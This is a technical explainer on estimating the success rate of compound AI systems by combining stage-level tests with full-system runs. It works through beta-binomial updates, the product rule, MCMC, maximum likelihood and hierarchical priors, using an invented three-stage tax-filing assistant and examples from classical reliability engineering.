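# Combining stage-level and full-system test results for compound AI systems with Bayesian models

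## What is tested in a compound AI system and why full runs are few

A compound AI system does a task using several interacting parts, such as calls to a language model, a retriever that looks up documents, or ordinary software tools. Its builders can test one part alone, cheaply and many times, or run the whole system from request to final result, which takes longer and often costs far more. Both kinds of test help estimate how often the whole system succeeds, and Bayesian models can combine their results into one estimate. Engineers developed most of these models in fields where full tests are even rarer, such as weapons, launch vehicles and nuclear plants.

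The definition of a compound AI system comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts it with an AI model, meaning a single statistical model that, for instance, predicts the next piece of text. One of its examples is Google's AlphaCode 2, in which a language model writes up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem and other components filter and score them. A simpler design is retrieval-augmented generation, where the system fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. By early 2024, staff at the data company Databricks had found that 60% of businesses' language-model applications used some form of retrieval-augmented generation, and that 30% chained several steps together. Builders choose compound designs partly for control, since they can filter a model's output or have another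 component verify it. But these designs also make success harder to track. It is easy to count how often a spam classifier is right, as Zaharia and colleagues point out, but an agent may do the same job through a varying number of steps and outside calls, any of which can go wrong.

### A document assistant with three stages

An assistant that prepares sales-tax filings for small firms might extract the dates, amounts and tax rates from a firm's uploaded invoices, compute the tax due, and then write the filing. In this example, all three steps call the same language model with different instructions. Each step is a stage, meaning a part of the pipeline whose output someone can mark right or wrong.

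A stage test examines one stage alone, on inputs the tester has prepared. To test the computation stage, the tester gives the model a correct list of amounts and rates and compares the resulting tax figure with the known answer. The extraction stage isn't run, so a misread invoice can't affect the result. *RaV-IDP* (2026), which describes a real system for extracting tables and other content from documents, uses the same approach. It tests every stage with its own dataset and measure, and either bypasses the other stages or holds them constant. It does this because a full-system test can miss a broken stage. The system may extract a table wrongly and still answer a question about the table correctly, through luck or a fallback.

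A full run starts from the raw folder and ends with the finished filing that the client gets, and each stage has to work with whatever the previous stage produced. But a failed run does not by itself show where the fault is. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) therefore recommends testing single components as well as the full system, and adds that component tests may miss faults that arise only when the components work together.

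The assistant is a series system, meaning it succeeds only if every stage succeeds. In the example no lucky repairs occur, so a correct filing implies three correct stages. Some published evaluations use similarly strict marking. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 300 tasks across 20 web applications and counts a task as a success only if the agent meets every criterion listed for it. The best agents succeeded on 62.3% of the tasks.

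### What full runs cost

In this setting, an agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *EarlyEval* that every step needs at least one call to the model and a single task can take dozens of steps. They collected the cost of one pass over several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking them) for three leading models as of June 2026. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) adds a much more expensive case, PaperBench, in which the agent must replicate published machine-learning papers from scratch.

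| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one pass | Cost per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Pro (web applications) | 300 | $166 to about $800 | $0.55 to $2.67 | Kerboua and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 500 | $715 to $935 | $1.43 to $1.87 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software faults with images) | 517 | $641 to $2,270 | $1.24 to $4.39 | Shi and colleagues |
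| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $122 to $1,305 | $0.74 to $7.91 | Shi and colleagues |
| PaperBench (replicating papers) | 20 | about $9,500 | about $475 | Hugging Face |

The cost per task depends heavily on the model and the software around it. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) puts a complete pass over SWE-bench Verified with GPT 5.2 Codex at only $225, or 45 cents a task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs from 8 cents to $32 a task on a smaller version of the same benchmark. For agents that operate robots, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) lists estimates of $12 to $60 a task and cites several evaluations that make only one to three attempts at each task.

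A single full run is often cheap, and the expense comes from needing many. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs over nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. Yet most of the benchmarks that Ndzomga took from that leaderboard record only one attempt per task, and Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts per task would raise the cost to about $320,000. A team still developing its system also has to pay for new runs after changing a prompt or model, because the earlier results no longer describe the current system.

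Besides money for model calls, full runs take time to set up and execute. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software, and that running one serially could take weeks. Each test also needs a known correct answer, which may require expert work. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to produce, nearly $4,000 a contract, because law students annotated the documents and experienced attorneys reviewed them. The tax assistant would face a milder form of the same problem. A short program can generate thousands of arithmetic exercises with answers for the computation stage, whereas a full run needs a realistic folder of invoices and a filing that an accountant has approved.

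Very small samples are therefore common. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents statistical methods designed to handle evaluations with fewer than 20 results. It notes that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in model output.

### What twenty full runs reveal

Suppose the builders of the tax assistant have results from 600 stage tests and 20 full runs. The numbers are made up, but the proportions are realistic.

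| Test | Passed | Attempted | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: extract the facts | 190 | 200 | 0.95 |
| Stage 2: compute the answer | 180 | 200 | 0.90 |
| Stage 3: write the filing | 184 | 200 | 0.92 |
| Full run | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |

The full runs alone give a first estimate of the assistant's true success rate, θ, which is the share of filings it would get right over a very long series of folders like those in the test. The observed share of 0.60 is a natural guess at θ, but 20 runs could easily have produced 10 or 14 passes instead of 12. A Bayesian estimate gives a weight to every possible value of θ.

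The weights before the results come in form the prior. A simple choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The results enter through the likelihood, which is the probability of getting exactly these results if θ had a particular value. If the runs do not influence one another, the chance of any particular sequence with 12 passes and 8 failures is θ¹²(1 − θ)⁸. There are 125,970 orders in which 12 passes and 8 failures can fall, so

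P(12 passes in 20 runs) = 125,970 × θ¹²(1 − θ)⁸.

This is the binomial formula. It gives 0.18 for θ = 0.6, 0.035 for θ = 0.4, and 0.0004 for θ = 0.9. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time would almost never pass only 12 of 20 runs, so the results are strong evidence against θ = 0.9.

Multiplying each value's prior weight by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the weights add up to one, gives the posterior: the state of belief after the results. For pass-or-fail data there is a shortcut. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Multiplying a beta curve by the likelihood of s successes and f failures only adds s and f to the exponents, and the outcome is another beta curve:

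Beta(a, b) and s successes, f failures → Beta(a + s, b + f).

This is the beta-binomial update, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small AI evaluations, starting from the uniform prior. With 12 passes and 8 failures, the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), becomes Beta(13, 9). The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), here 13/22 or 0.59. This is slightly below the observed pass rate of 0.60 because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra pass and one extra failure.

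The spread of the posterior matters more than its mean. If the prior and the binomial model are sound, θ has a 95% probability of lying between 0.38 and 0.78, the credible interval that leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. There is also a 19% probability that the assistant fails more often than it succeeds, and a 6% probability that it gets more than three-quarters of filings right. A client deciding whether to rely on the assistant learns little from an interval 40 percentage points wide. The extraction stage, which has 200 tests, has a posterior of Beta(191, 11) and a narrower interval of about 0.91 to 0.97.

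More full runs narrow the interval slowly, because its width shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Estimating a rate near 0.6 to within five percentage points either way takes about 370 runs. Those runs would cost roughly $200 at the cheapest WebArena-Pro price and about $176,000 at PaperBench prices. A team that can test its system at the lower price should probably just buy the runs.

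Many AI evaluations instead calculate the interval as the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula relies on the central limit theorem and therefore needs large samples. For 12 passes in 20 it gives 0.39 to 0.81, close to the Bayesian answer, but it is unreliable when the observed share is near 0 or 1. If the assistant had passed all 20 runs, the formula would have given an interval of zero width, implying certainty that the assistant never fails, while the beta-binomial update would have given an interval starting at 0.84. Bowyer and colleagues tested both methods on simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

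### Two estimates that disagree

The 600 stage tests offer a second route to the same quantity. Multiplying the three stage rates gives

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.787.

This product rule, which engineers know as Lusser's law, is the standard way to calculate the reliability of a series system from the reliability of its components. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, lists two assumptions behind the rule: the system fails when the first component fails, and the components fail independently of one another. The tax assistant satisfies the first by construction. The stage tests provide no evidence about the second, because each test involves only one stage.

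If the true rate were 0.787, 20 full runs would produce between 15 and 16 passes on average, but the assistant passed only 12. The stage-based figure is just above the credible interval from the full runs and just inside the interval from the standard-error formula, so whether it falls inside or outside an interval should not be given much weight. It is more useful to calculate that, with a true rate of 0.787, the assistant would pass 12 or fewer of 20 runs about 4.6% of the time. The stage rates are also uncertain enough to move their product by about five points either way, which makes chance a slightly more plausible explanation for the shortfall, though still not a very convincing one.

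Two causes other than chance could explain the tax assistant's shortfall of nearly 19 points. The stages may not be independent. All three call the same model, and success at one stage of a run may change the chance of success at the next, in which case multiplying the separate rates no longer gives the right answer. Or the stage scores may not hold inside the pipeline, where the computation stage receives the model's own extraction instead of a tidy list from the tester. Gaps of this size do occur in practice. In *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), three AI research systems scored 12 to 21 points higher on average when they worked through the stages separately than when they worked from end to end, although part of that gap comes from early errors spoiling later stages, which multiplication already allows for in a series system. The totals in the table are not enough to tell whether the tax assistant's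 shortfall comes from chance, dependence between the stages, or stage scores that don't hold in the pipeline.

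## The series model: one likelihood for stage tests and full runs

If the tax assistant's stages fail independently, its stage tests and full runs are evidence about the same three unknowns, the true success rates p₁, p₂ and p₃ of extraction, computation and writing. The assistant is a series system, so its overall success rate θ is then p₁p₂p₃, which adds no fourth unknown. A single likelihood can therefore cover all 620 results.

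Each group of stage tests contributes a binomial term like the one for the full runs. The extraction stage passed 190 of 200 tests, which gives p₁¹⁹⁰(1 − p₁)¹⁰. The number of orders in which the passes could fall is the same for every value of p₁, so it has no effect on the posterior. The full runs contribute θ¹²(1 − θ)⁸ as before, except that p₁p₂p₃ now takes the place of θ:

L(p₁, p₂, p₃) ∝ p₁¹⁹⁰(1 − p₁)¹⁰ × p₂¹⁸⁰(1 − p₂)²⁰ × p₃¹⁸⁴(1 − p₃)¹⁶ × (p₁p₂p₃)¹²(1 − p₁p₂p₃)⁸.

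The likelihood for any other series system has the same form, with one term per stage and one for the full runs. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, write it out for a three-component system with 23 component tests and 12 system tests.

Unlike the stage terms, the last term holds only if the stages are independent within a run and have the same rates in the pipeline as in their stage tests. The assistant's shortfall cast doubt on both conditions.

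### Getting a posterior by simulation

The beta-binomial shortcut no longer works, because the factor (1 − p₁p₂p₃)⁸ ties the three rates together and does not split into one piece per stage. Simulation gets around this. Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, describes a procedure simple enough for a spreadsheet. With uniform priors on the three stage rates (a choice that matters more than it seems), it goes as follows for the tax assistant:

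1. Draw p₁ from Beta(191, 11), p₂ from Beta(181, 21) and p₃ from Beta(185, 17), which are the posteriors from the stage tests alone.
2. Multiply the three draws to get a candidate value of θ.
3. Simulate 20 full runs that each succeed with probability θ, and count the passes.
4. Keep the candidate if the count is exactly 12. Otherwise discard it.

The filter keeps each candidate with a probability equal to its chance of producing the observed result, which has the same effect as multiplying by the likelihood. The remaining values are an exact sample from the posterior. Here the filter keeps about 4% of candidates, so 100,000 draws leave roughly 4,000 values.

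With hundreds of full runs, almost no simulated count would match the observed one, so the procedure would discard nearly all its draws. The usual tool in that case is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that step through the possible values, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006) use a version called the random walk Metropolis algorithm, which changes one rate at a time.

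Suppose the walk is at p₁ = 0.95, p₂ = 0.90 and p₃ = 0.92, and the next random proposal lowers p₁ to 0.94. The extraction test results are 0.83 times as probable at the new value. The full-run results are 1.19 times as probable, because a lower p₁ makes their eight failures more likely. With a uniform prior, the ratio of the new posterior weight to the old is 0.83 × 1.19, or 0.99. The algorithm accepts every proposal that raises the weight and accepts any other with a probability equal to the ratio, so it has a 99% chance of accepting this one. If it rejects the proposal, p₁ stays at 0.95. It then proposes a change to p₂, then to p₃, and records the product p₁p₂p₃. After many thousands of rounds, once the early ones are discarded, the recorded products form a sample from the posterior of θ.

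For the tax assistant the combined posterior lies close to the stage-based one:

| Evidence used | Posterior mean of θ | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 full runs | 0.59 | 0.38 to 0.78 |
| 600 stage tests | 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.81 |

Adding the full runs lowers the stage-based mean by only about 1.5 percentage points. The interval narrows slightly even though the two sources disagree, and the combined posterior gives almost no probability to a rate of 0.60 or below.

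### How engineers combined the levels before fast computers

A reliability handbook from NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their systems, traces the product rule to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War. Methods for combining component tests with system tests came later. In *Incorporating Component and System Test Data into the Same Assessment* (1976), Mastran argued that when system tests provide no information about individual components, classical statistics cannot use both kinds of data except in trivial cases, and he offered a Bayesian procedure that can.

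For pass-or-fail data, Mastran's procedure works with the moments of the distribution, meaning the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on. Moments suit a series system well because, if the beliefs about the stage rates are independent, the average of θ² is the product of the averages of p₁², p₂² and p₃², and the same holds for every other power. An analyst could get the mean and spread of the posterior this way without drawing the curve.

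Martz, Waller and Fickas published a more flexible method in 1988. *The reliability of a series system of repairable subsystems* (Hulting and Robinson, 1994) describes it as accepting pass-or-fail data at any level of the system. The method replaces the distribution of a product with a beta distribution that has the same mean and spread, so the ordinary update works again. The stage tests of the tax assistant give θ a mean of 0.776 and a standard deviation of 0.028, which correspond to about Beta(170, 49). Adding the 12 passes and 8 failures gives Beta(182, 57), with a mean of 0.76. The result of this hand calculation agrees with the simulation to two decimal places.

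Martz and Waller (1990), in *Bayesian Reliability Analysis of Complex Series/Parallel Systems of Binomial Subsystems and Components*, extended the approach to systems with backup components and applied it to the emergency coolant injection system of a US nuclear reactor. Hulting and Robinson added component lifetimes and repair histories. More recently, Buontempo (2013), in *Assessing System Reliability with Limited Flight Testing*, considers using component information in a Bayesian analysis of US missile interceptors that have had few flight tests.

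By 2006, when Wilson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reviewed the field, MCMC had made the approximations unnecessary. They multiply the likelihoods of all the data sets by the priors and sample from the result. The data can be of a different kind for each component. One of their examples combines pass-or-fail tests of the whole system with pass-or-fail tests of one component, lifetimes of another, and measurements of gradual wear in a third.

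In another example, Wilson and colleagues examine how much the component tests add. The system works only if all three of its components work. They use 20 tests of each component and 10 tests of the full system, each recording the time until failure. The posterior for the system's reliability was narrower than the posterior for any single component, which they take as a sign that the component tests helped. But they judged that 60 extra system tests, or even 20, would have helped more. They describe component tests as particularly helpful when full-system tests are sparse, but they don't estimate how many component tests are worth one system test.

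### How many full runs the stage tests are worth

For pass-or-fail data a short derivation gives that number. It uses the delta method, which estimates how much a calculated quantity varies from how much its inputs vary. If the measured rate of stage i is off by a small amount d, the product is off by about θ × d/pᵢ. The measured rate of a stage with nᵢ tests has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ. Squaring the first expression, putting in the second and adding up the stages gives

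variance of the product ≈ θ² × [(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) + (1 − p₃)/(n₃p₃)].

For the tax assistant, the three terms in the bracket are 0.000263, 0.000556 and 0.000435. Computation contributes the most because it is the weakest stage. The terms sum to 0.001254, and multiplying by 0.787² gives a variance of 0.000776. Its square root, the standard error of the stage-based estimate, is 0.028.

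N full runs would give an estimate with variance θ(1 − θ)/N. Setting this equal to 0.000776 and solving for N gives

N = (0.787 × 0.213)/0.000776 ≈ 216.

The 600 stage tests are therefore worth 216 equivalent full runs, the number of full runs that would give as much information if the series model is right. This explains why the combined estimate hardly moves. It is close to a weighted average, with 216 runs' worth of evidence at 0.787 and 20 runs' worth at 0.60:

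(216 × 0.787 + 20 × 0.60)/236 = 0.771.

The simulation gave 0.76 because its uniform priors add an imaginary pass and an imaginary failure to each stage's record.

In any series system under these assumptions, n tests of each stage count for N full runs, where N/n equals (1 − θ)/θ divided by the sum of the (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ and is never below one. Here the ratio is 0.271/0.251, or 1.08, so 200 tests of each stage count for more than 200 full runs. Three separate tests can reveal two faulty stages, whereas a failed run counts as one failure however many stages went wrong. Wilson and colleagues found that stage tests counted for fewer full runs, but they were fitting lifetime curves, so their result does not contradict this one.

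When the stage samples are smaller, the full runs can outweigh the stage tests. In Wilson and Fronczyk's example, the components passed 8 of 10, 7 of 9 and 3 of 4 tests, and the product of their pass rates is 0.47. The whole system passed 10 of 12. By the same formula, the 23 component tests carry about as much information as 8 full runs, compared with the 12 actual runs. The most likely system pass rate given both sets of tests is 0.68.

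All these weights depend on the model, and the formula counts only random error in the stage scores. If the product rule is wrong for the tax assistant, more stage testing reduces the stated uncertainty of the combined estimate without making it more accurate. With ten times as many stage tests and the same pass rates, the stages would count as much as about 2,160 full runs. The combined estimate would then be 0.785, and the 12 passes in 20 full runs would barely affect it. To allow for stages that work well separately but worse together, the model needs an extra parameter, such as a gap term for the difference between the predicted and observed rates.

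### The same likelihood without a prior

Mastran's claim about classical statistics no longer holds. *System Reliability Estimation and Confidence Regions from Subsystem and Full System Tests* (Spall, 2009) combines the two kinds of data by maximum likelihood, choosing the rates that make the observed results most probable. It uses the likelihood written out above, without a prior.

At the maximum, a small change in any of the rates leaves the likelihood level. Spall's equation for this condition has to be solved numerically, but for the tax assistant it rearranges into a form that is easy to read:

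estimate for stage i = (passes − c)/(tests − c), where c = 8θ/(1 − θ) − 12.

The solution is θ = 0.771, the same as the weighted average. At that rate, 8 failures would normally come with about 27 passes, but the assistant recorded only 12. The difference, 15, is c, and the method subtracts it from the passes recorded for every stage. The stage estimates fall from 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 to 0.946, 0.892 and 0.914. The method therefore attributes part of the shortfall to each stage, although the totals don't show which stages caused it.

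The model can also attribute most of the disagreement between component and system tests to one part. In *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests*, Maranzano and Spall (2022) altered the data for a reactor's coolant injection system so that the two levels disagreed. The component tests alone implied a system failure rate of about 0.00015, while 5 of 500 system tests failed. The combined estimate of the system's success rate was 0.9958, which the method reached mostly by lowering the estimated success rate of one type of check valve from 0.990 to 0.938. That valve had only 100 tests and a strong influence on the system, so changing its estimate was the easiest way to reconcile the two levels. An engineer who took the revised figure as a diagnosis might replace a good valve.

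Maranzano and Spall's main example uses real data on an aircraft and its connection to a missile, with nine subsystems in series. The product of the subsystem pass rates is 0.954, while the full system passed 191 of 205 tests (0.932). The maximum-likelihood estimate for the full system is 0.941, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.921 to 0.962. The shortcut from the tax assistant example, which here counts the 1,410 subsystem tests as about 159 full-system tests, also gives a weighted average of 0.941. When Maranzano and Spall raised the number of full-system tests to 1,000 at the same pass rate, the estimate fell to 0.935.

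An earlier Bayesian analysis of the same data gave 0.927, lower than the estimate from either source of data alone, with a 90% interval of 0.925 to 0.928. An interval that narrow would normally require tens of thousands of full-system tests. Maranzano and Spall attribute the difference to the prior distributions, which needed 20 parameters. Their comparison is a good reason to run both methods. If the Bayesian answer is much more certain than the maximum-likelihood one, the extra certainty comes from the prior, and someone should be able to defend that prior.

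Maximum likelihood gives only a single best value, so the uncertainty needs a separate calculation. Maranzano and Spall use either a normal approximation or a bootstrap. For the bootstrap, they treat the estimated rates as true, simulate many data sets of the original size, re-estimate θ from each, and take the interval from the spread of those estimates. For the coolant system, the normal approximation put a substantial part of its probability on success rates above 1.

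### Failed runs whose cause is partly known

So far each full run has counted only as a pass or a failure. Logs usually show more. A reviewer who opens the log of a wrong filing can often see that the extraction was right, or that the tax figure was already wrong before the writing began. Wilson and colleagues give a likelihood for such cases, which Anderson-Cook and others had developed for a weapon system. It sorts the components of each test into three sets: those known to have worked (C₁), those known to have failed (C₂), and a group of suspects of which at least one failed (C₃). The probability of the observation is

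(product of pₖ over C₁) × (product of 1 − pₖ over C₂) × (1 − product of pₖ over C₃).

If there are no suspects, the last factor drops out. A component goes in none of the sets if the test revealed nothing about it.

Suppose the eight failed runs of the tax assistant divide as follows:

| What the log shows | Runs | Factor for each run |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction wrong | 2 | 1 − p₁ |
| Extraction right, computation wrong | 3 | p₁(1 − p₂) |
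| Extraction right, fault in computation or writing | 3 | p₁(1 − p₂p₃) |

In runs with a wrong extraction, the later stages had no fair chance to succeed, so they contribute no factors to the likelihood. The same goes for the writing stage when the computation was wrong. Each of the 12 passed runs still contributes p₁p₂p₃. With these factors in place of the old full-run term, the most likely stage rates become 0.945, 0.886 and 0.920. The estimate for computation is now lower and the estimate for writing higher, but the product of the three rates is 0.770, almost the same as before. Reading the logs therefore helps a team decide which stage to repair, but under the series model it hardly changes the estimate for the whole system.

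The table implies that extraction succeeded in 18 of the 20 full runs. Adding those 18 passes and 2 failures to the 200 extraction tests while also keeping the full-run term counts the same events twice. Graves, Hamada and colleagues (2008), in *Using simultaneous higher-level and partial lower-level data in reliability assessments*, call it "a mistake" to treat results from different levels of the same test as independent. Jackson and Mosleh (2012), in *Downwards inference*, call such data overlapping and warn that methods built for separate data sets can lose information from them or lead to wrong conclusions.

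The error can be large. If a team credits every stage with a pass for each of the 12 successful runs and then also enters all 20 full runs, the full-run part of the likelihood becomes θ²⁴(1 − θ)⁸, which peaks at 24/32, or 0.75, instead of 12/20, or 0.60. Counting the successes twice and the failures once hides most of the disagreement with the stage tests.

As Botts points out, a passed test of a series system implies a pass for every component, so an analyst can add a pass directly to each component's record, as long as they don't count the run again. If a run fails for an unknown reason, the analyst needs the joint likelihood.

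### The product rule in AI workflows

Recent work on AI workflows mostly uses the product rule to predict a whole system's success from its parts. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) multiplies the reliabilities of agents working in sequence to get their combined reliability. Other papers assume every step has the same success rate, so the product is that rate raised to the number of steps. At 99% per step, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates 90.4% success over 10 steps and 36.6% over 100.

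*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), which concerns an agent in use at businesses, adds a check after each step. If the check catches a real error with probability c and repairs it with probability r, but also flags correct work with probability f and then spoils it with probability b, a step's success rate changes from p to

p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

If the tax assistant's computation stage had such a check with c = 0.8, r = 0.7, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the stage's rate would rise from 0.90 to 0.929, and the product for the whole assistant from 0.787 to 0.812. A check that often spoils correct work can lower the rate instead.

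*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) reports a year-long pilot of a workflow system at three clinics, in which 8,473 of 8,728 runs completed (97.08%). Each run contained one measured call to an outside system, which created an order in the clinic's electronic health records. Morris and colleagues use this rate to calculate that, if calls fail independently and at the same rate, a workflow with five such calls would have all of them succeed about 86% of the time (0.9708⁵), and one with ten about 74% of the time.

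Those two figures are projections, because no run in the pilot had more than one measured call. Most failures came from missing permissions and faulty patient records, so the 97.08% is weak evidence of how often a language model gets a step right. Morris and colleagues themselves call the independence assumption unrealistic. A shared outage can make several calls fail together, and retries or human help can rescue a run. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) makes the same objection to the product rule for AI components that share models, data or infrastructure.

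The pilot's results show how much the assumption can matter. The success rate was 98.96% at the clinic with the most runs and 88.90% at another, which belonged to a larger healthcare group with more complicated permissions for placing orders. A ten-call workflow would make all its calls at the same clinic. Raising each clinic's success rate to the tenth power and then averaging the results, weighted by number of runs, gives about 79% instead of 74%.

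## Priors: sharing information between stages and keeping the levels consistent

The joint likelihood for stage tests and full runs needs a prior. The uniform priors on the tax assistant's stages make two assumptions that are easy to miss. First, they treat the stage success rates as unrelated, so 200 tests of extraction provide no information about writing, even though the same language model does both. Second, they imply a pessimistic average success rate of one in eight for the whole assistant before any test.

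### Partial pooling

Suppose the builders add a fourth stage, which decides which purchases are exempt from sales tax. Only a tax specialist can write test cases for it, so there are just 10, and the stage passes 7. With a uniform prior, its success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.89. Pooling the results from all four stages gives 561 passes in 610 tests, or 0.92, but this assumes the stages are equally good, which is implausible.

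Partial pooling is a compromise. It estimates related rates together and moves each towards the group average by an amount that depends on the data. The usual model works with the logit of a rate, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns the range from 0 to 1 into the whole number line:

logit pᵢ ~ Normal(μ, σ²).

Here μ is the centre of the group and σ measures how much the stages really differ. The analyst gives μ and σ their own priors and estimates both parameters along with the stage rates. A prior layered like this is called hierarchical.

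The effect is easiest to see with μ and σ held fixed. The first three stages have observed logits of 2.94, 2.20 and 2.44, so 2.5 (a rate of 0.92) is a reasonable value for μ. With σ = 0.5, about two-thirds of such stages would have rates between 0.88 and 0.95. If x is the logit of the new stage's rate p, the most probable x satisfies

10p = 7 + (2.5 − x)/σ².

The left side is the number of passes to expect in 10 tests. On the right, the prior adds (2.5 − x)/σ² passes to the 7 observed. The solution is p = 0.88, with the prior contributing nearly two passes. If the stage had passed 140 of 200 tests instead, the same prior would add six passes to the 140 and the estimate would be 0.73. The ten-test estimate also depends heavily on σ:

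| σ, the true spread between stages | Estimate for a stage that passed 7 of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.74 |

Three well-tested stages are too few to estimate σ precisely. If their true rates were identical, random error alone would scatter their scores this widely about one time in six, and if σ were 1, their scores would fall this close together about one time in eight. Both possibilities are plausible, so the estimate of σ depends heavily on the analyst's prior.

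Pooling also changes the estimate for the whole assistant. Multiplying the other three stages' combined 0.787 by the exemption stage's unpooled 0.70 gives 0.55, while using the pooled 0.88 gives 0.70. If the exemption stage is weak, pooling hides that weakness. The team should report both figures and get more test cases from the specialist.

Pooling has little effect on the well-tested stages. With σ = 0.5 their rates become 0.944, 0.905 and 0.921, and the product is 0.786 instead of 0.787.

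### When stages are similar enough to pool

The Bayesian model treats the stages as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the analyst has no reason to expect one stage to do better than another. This is doubtful for the exemption stage, because it needs legal judgement and the others mostly don't. Sharing a language model makes the stages somewhat alike, but it doesn't make their tasks equally hard.

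Wilson and Fronczyk recommend hierarchical models for quantities that are "similar but not identical". In one of their examples, a torpedo is dropped from five types of aircraft. Each type has its own average miss distance, and the five averages come from a common normal distribution. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar model for the share of items with a certain feature, which varies between production lots. The closest equivalent for the tax assistant would be a single stage tested on several kinds of invoice, or under several versions of its instructions.

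If a known difference divides the group, the model can include it. *A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems* (Johnson, Moosman and Cotter, 2005) estimates the reliability of new systems from the records of comparable ones, and adds a quality index to treat systems from experienced and inexperienced manufacturers separately. The tax assistant's builders could likewise give legal and clerical stages different values of μ, but with only one legal stage they would have almost no data for estimating the legal value.

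Information can also come from an expert or from tests of an earlier version. Wilson and Fronczyk credit a 2003 model by Johnson, Graves, Hamada and Reese with a convenient prior for this purpose. Wilson and colleagues cite the same model as an example of a much larger system with pass-or-fail data at every level and no ageing. If the earlier evidence suggests a rate r and deserves the weight of w tests, the prior is proportional to

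p^(wr) × (1 − p)^(w(1−r)).

This adds wr passes and w(1 − r) failures to the record. Setting w = 0 gives the uniform prior. In a made-up example, Wilson and Fronczyk count 17 earlier tests of a bomb as 7 because the test conditions were only partly realistic.

Choosing w is the hard part. Reese (2014), in *Mixing Apples and Oranges*, suggests giving the weight its own prior when it is unclear how much an expert's opinion should count. For historical data he describes a "commensurate" prior, which has a parameter for how well the old results match the new ones. Depending on this parameter, the model can do anything from ignoring the old data to treating them as equal to the new. This would suit a team that has just changed its model or prompt and doesn't want to discard every earlier result. Another model, by Reese, Wilson and colleagues, pools similar components and accepts prior information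 about a component, a subsystem or the whole system.

### Pooling in AI evaluations

Luettgau and colleagues brought hierarchical models to AI testing with HiBayES. The method models repeated attempts at each question, questions within a topic, and topics within a domain together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another. By comparison, conventional t-tests need at least 20 to 30 results per group as a rule of thumb.

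Luettgau and colleagues summarize three trials of the method on public benchmarks. The first estimates one model's performance on benchmarks of unequal size, which a t-test can handle only by padding or discarding results. The second compares two models across several topics and gives differences similar to those from t-tests, with more detail about their uncertainty. The third covers four models on GAIA, a set of research questions for agents. Agents solved some tasks every time and others never, and a statistical model that let the success rate vary fit these results better than a plain binomial model. The true success rates in these trials are unknown, so the trials can't show which method is more accurate.

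HiBayES pools parallel scores but doesn't relate a system's stage-level results to its full-system results. To do both, an analyst of the tax assistant would have to combine the hierarchical prior from HiBayES with the joint likelihood.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, do predict a whole agent from its parts. They divide an agent into a language model and a scaffold, meaning the tools, instructions and other software around the model. Each part has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and

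logit(chance of success) = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty.

The effects of the model and scaffold are added together, unlike the rates of stages in a series system, which multiply. Because many agents share a model or a scaffold, their results help predict how an untested pairing will perform.

To check this, Ge and colleagues held out agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The baseline ignored the agent and used each task's average success rate. The upper bound came from a fit that included the held-out results.

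| Benchmark | Baseline | Model and scaffold abilities | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

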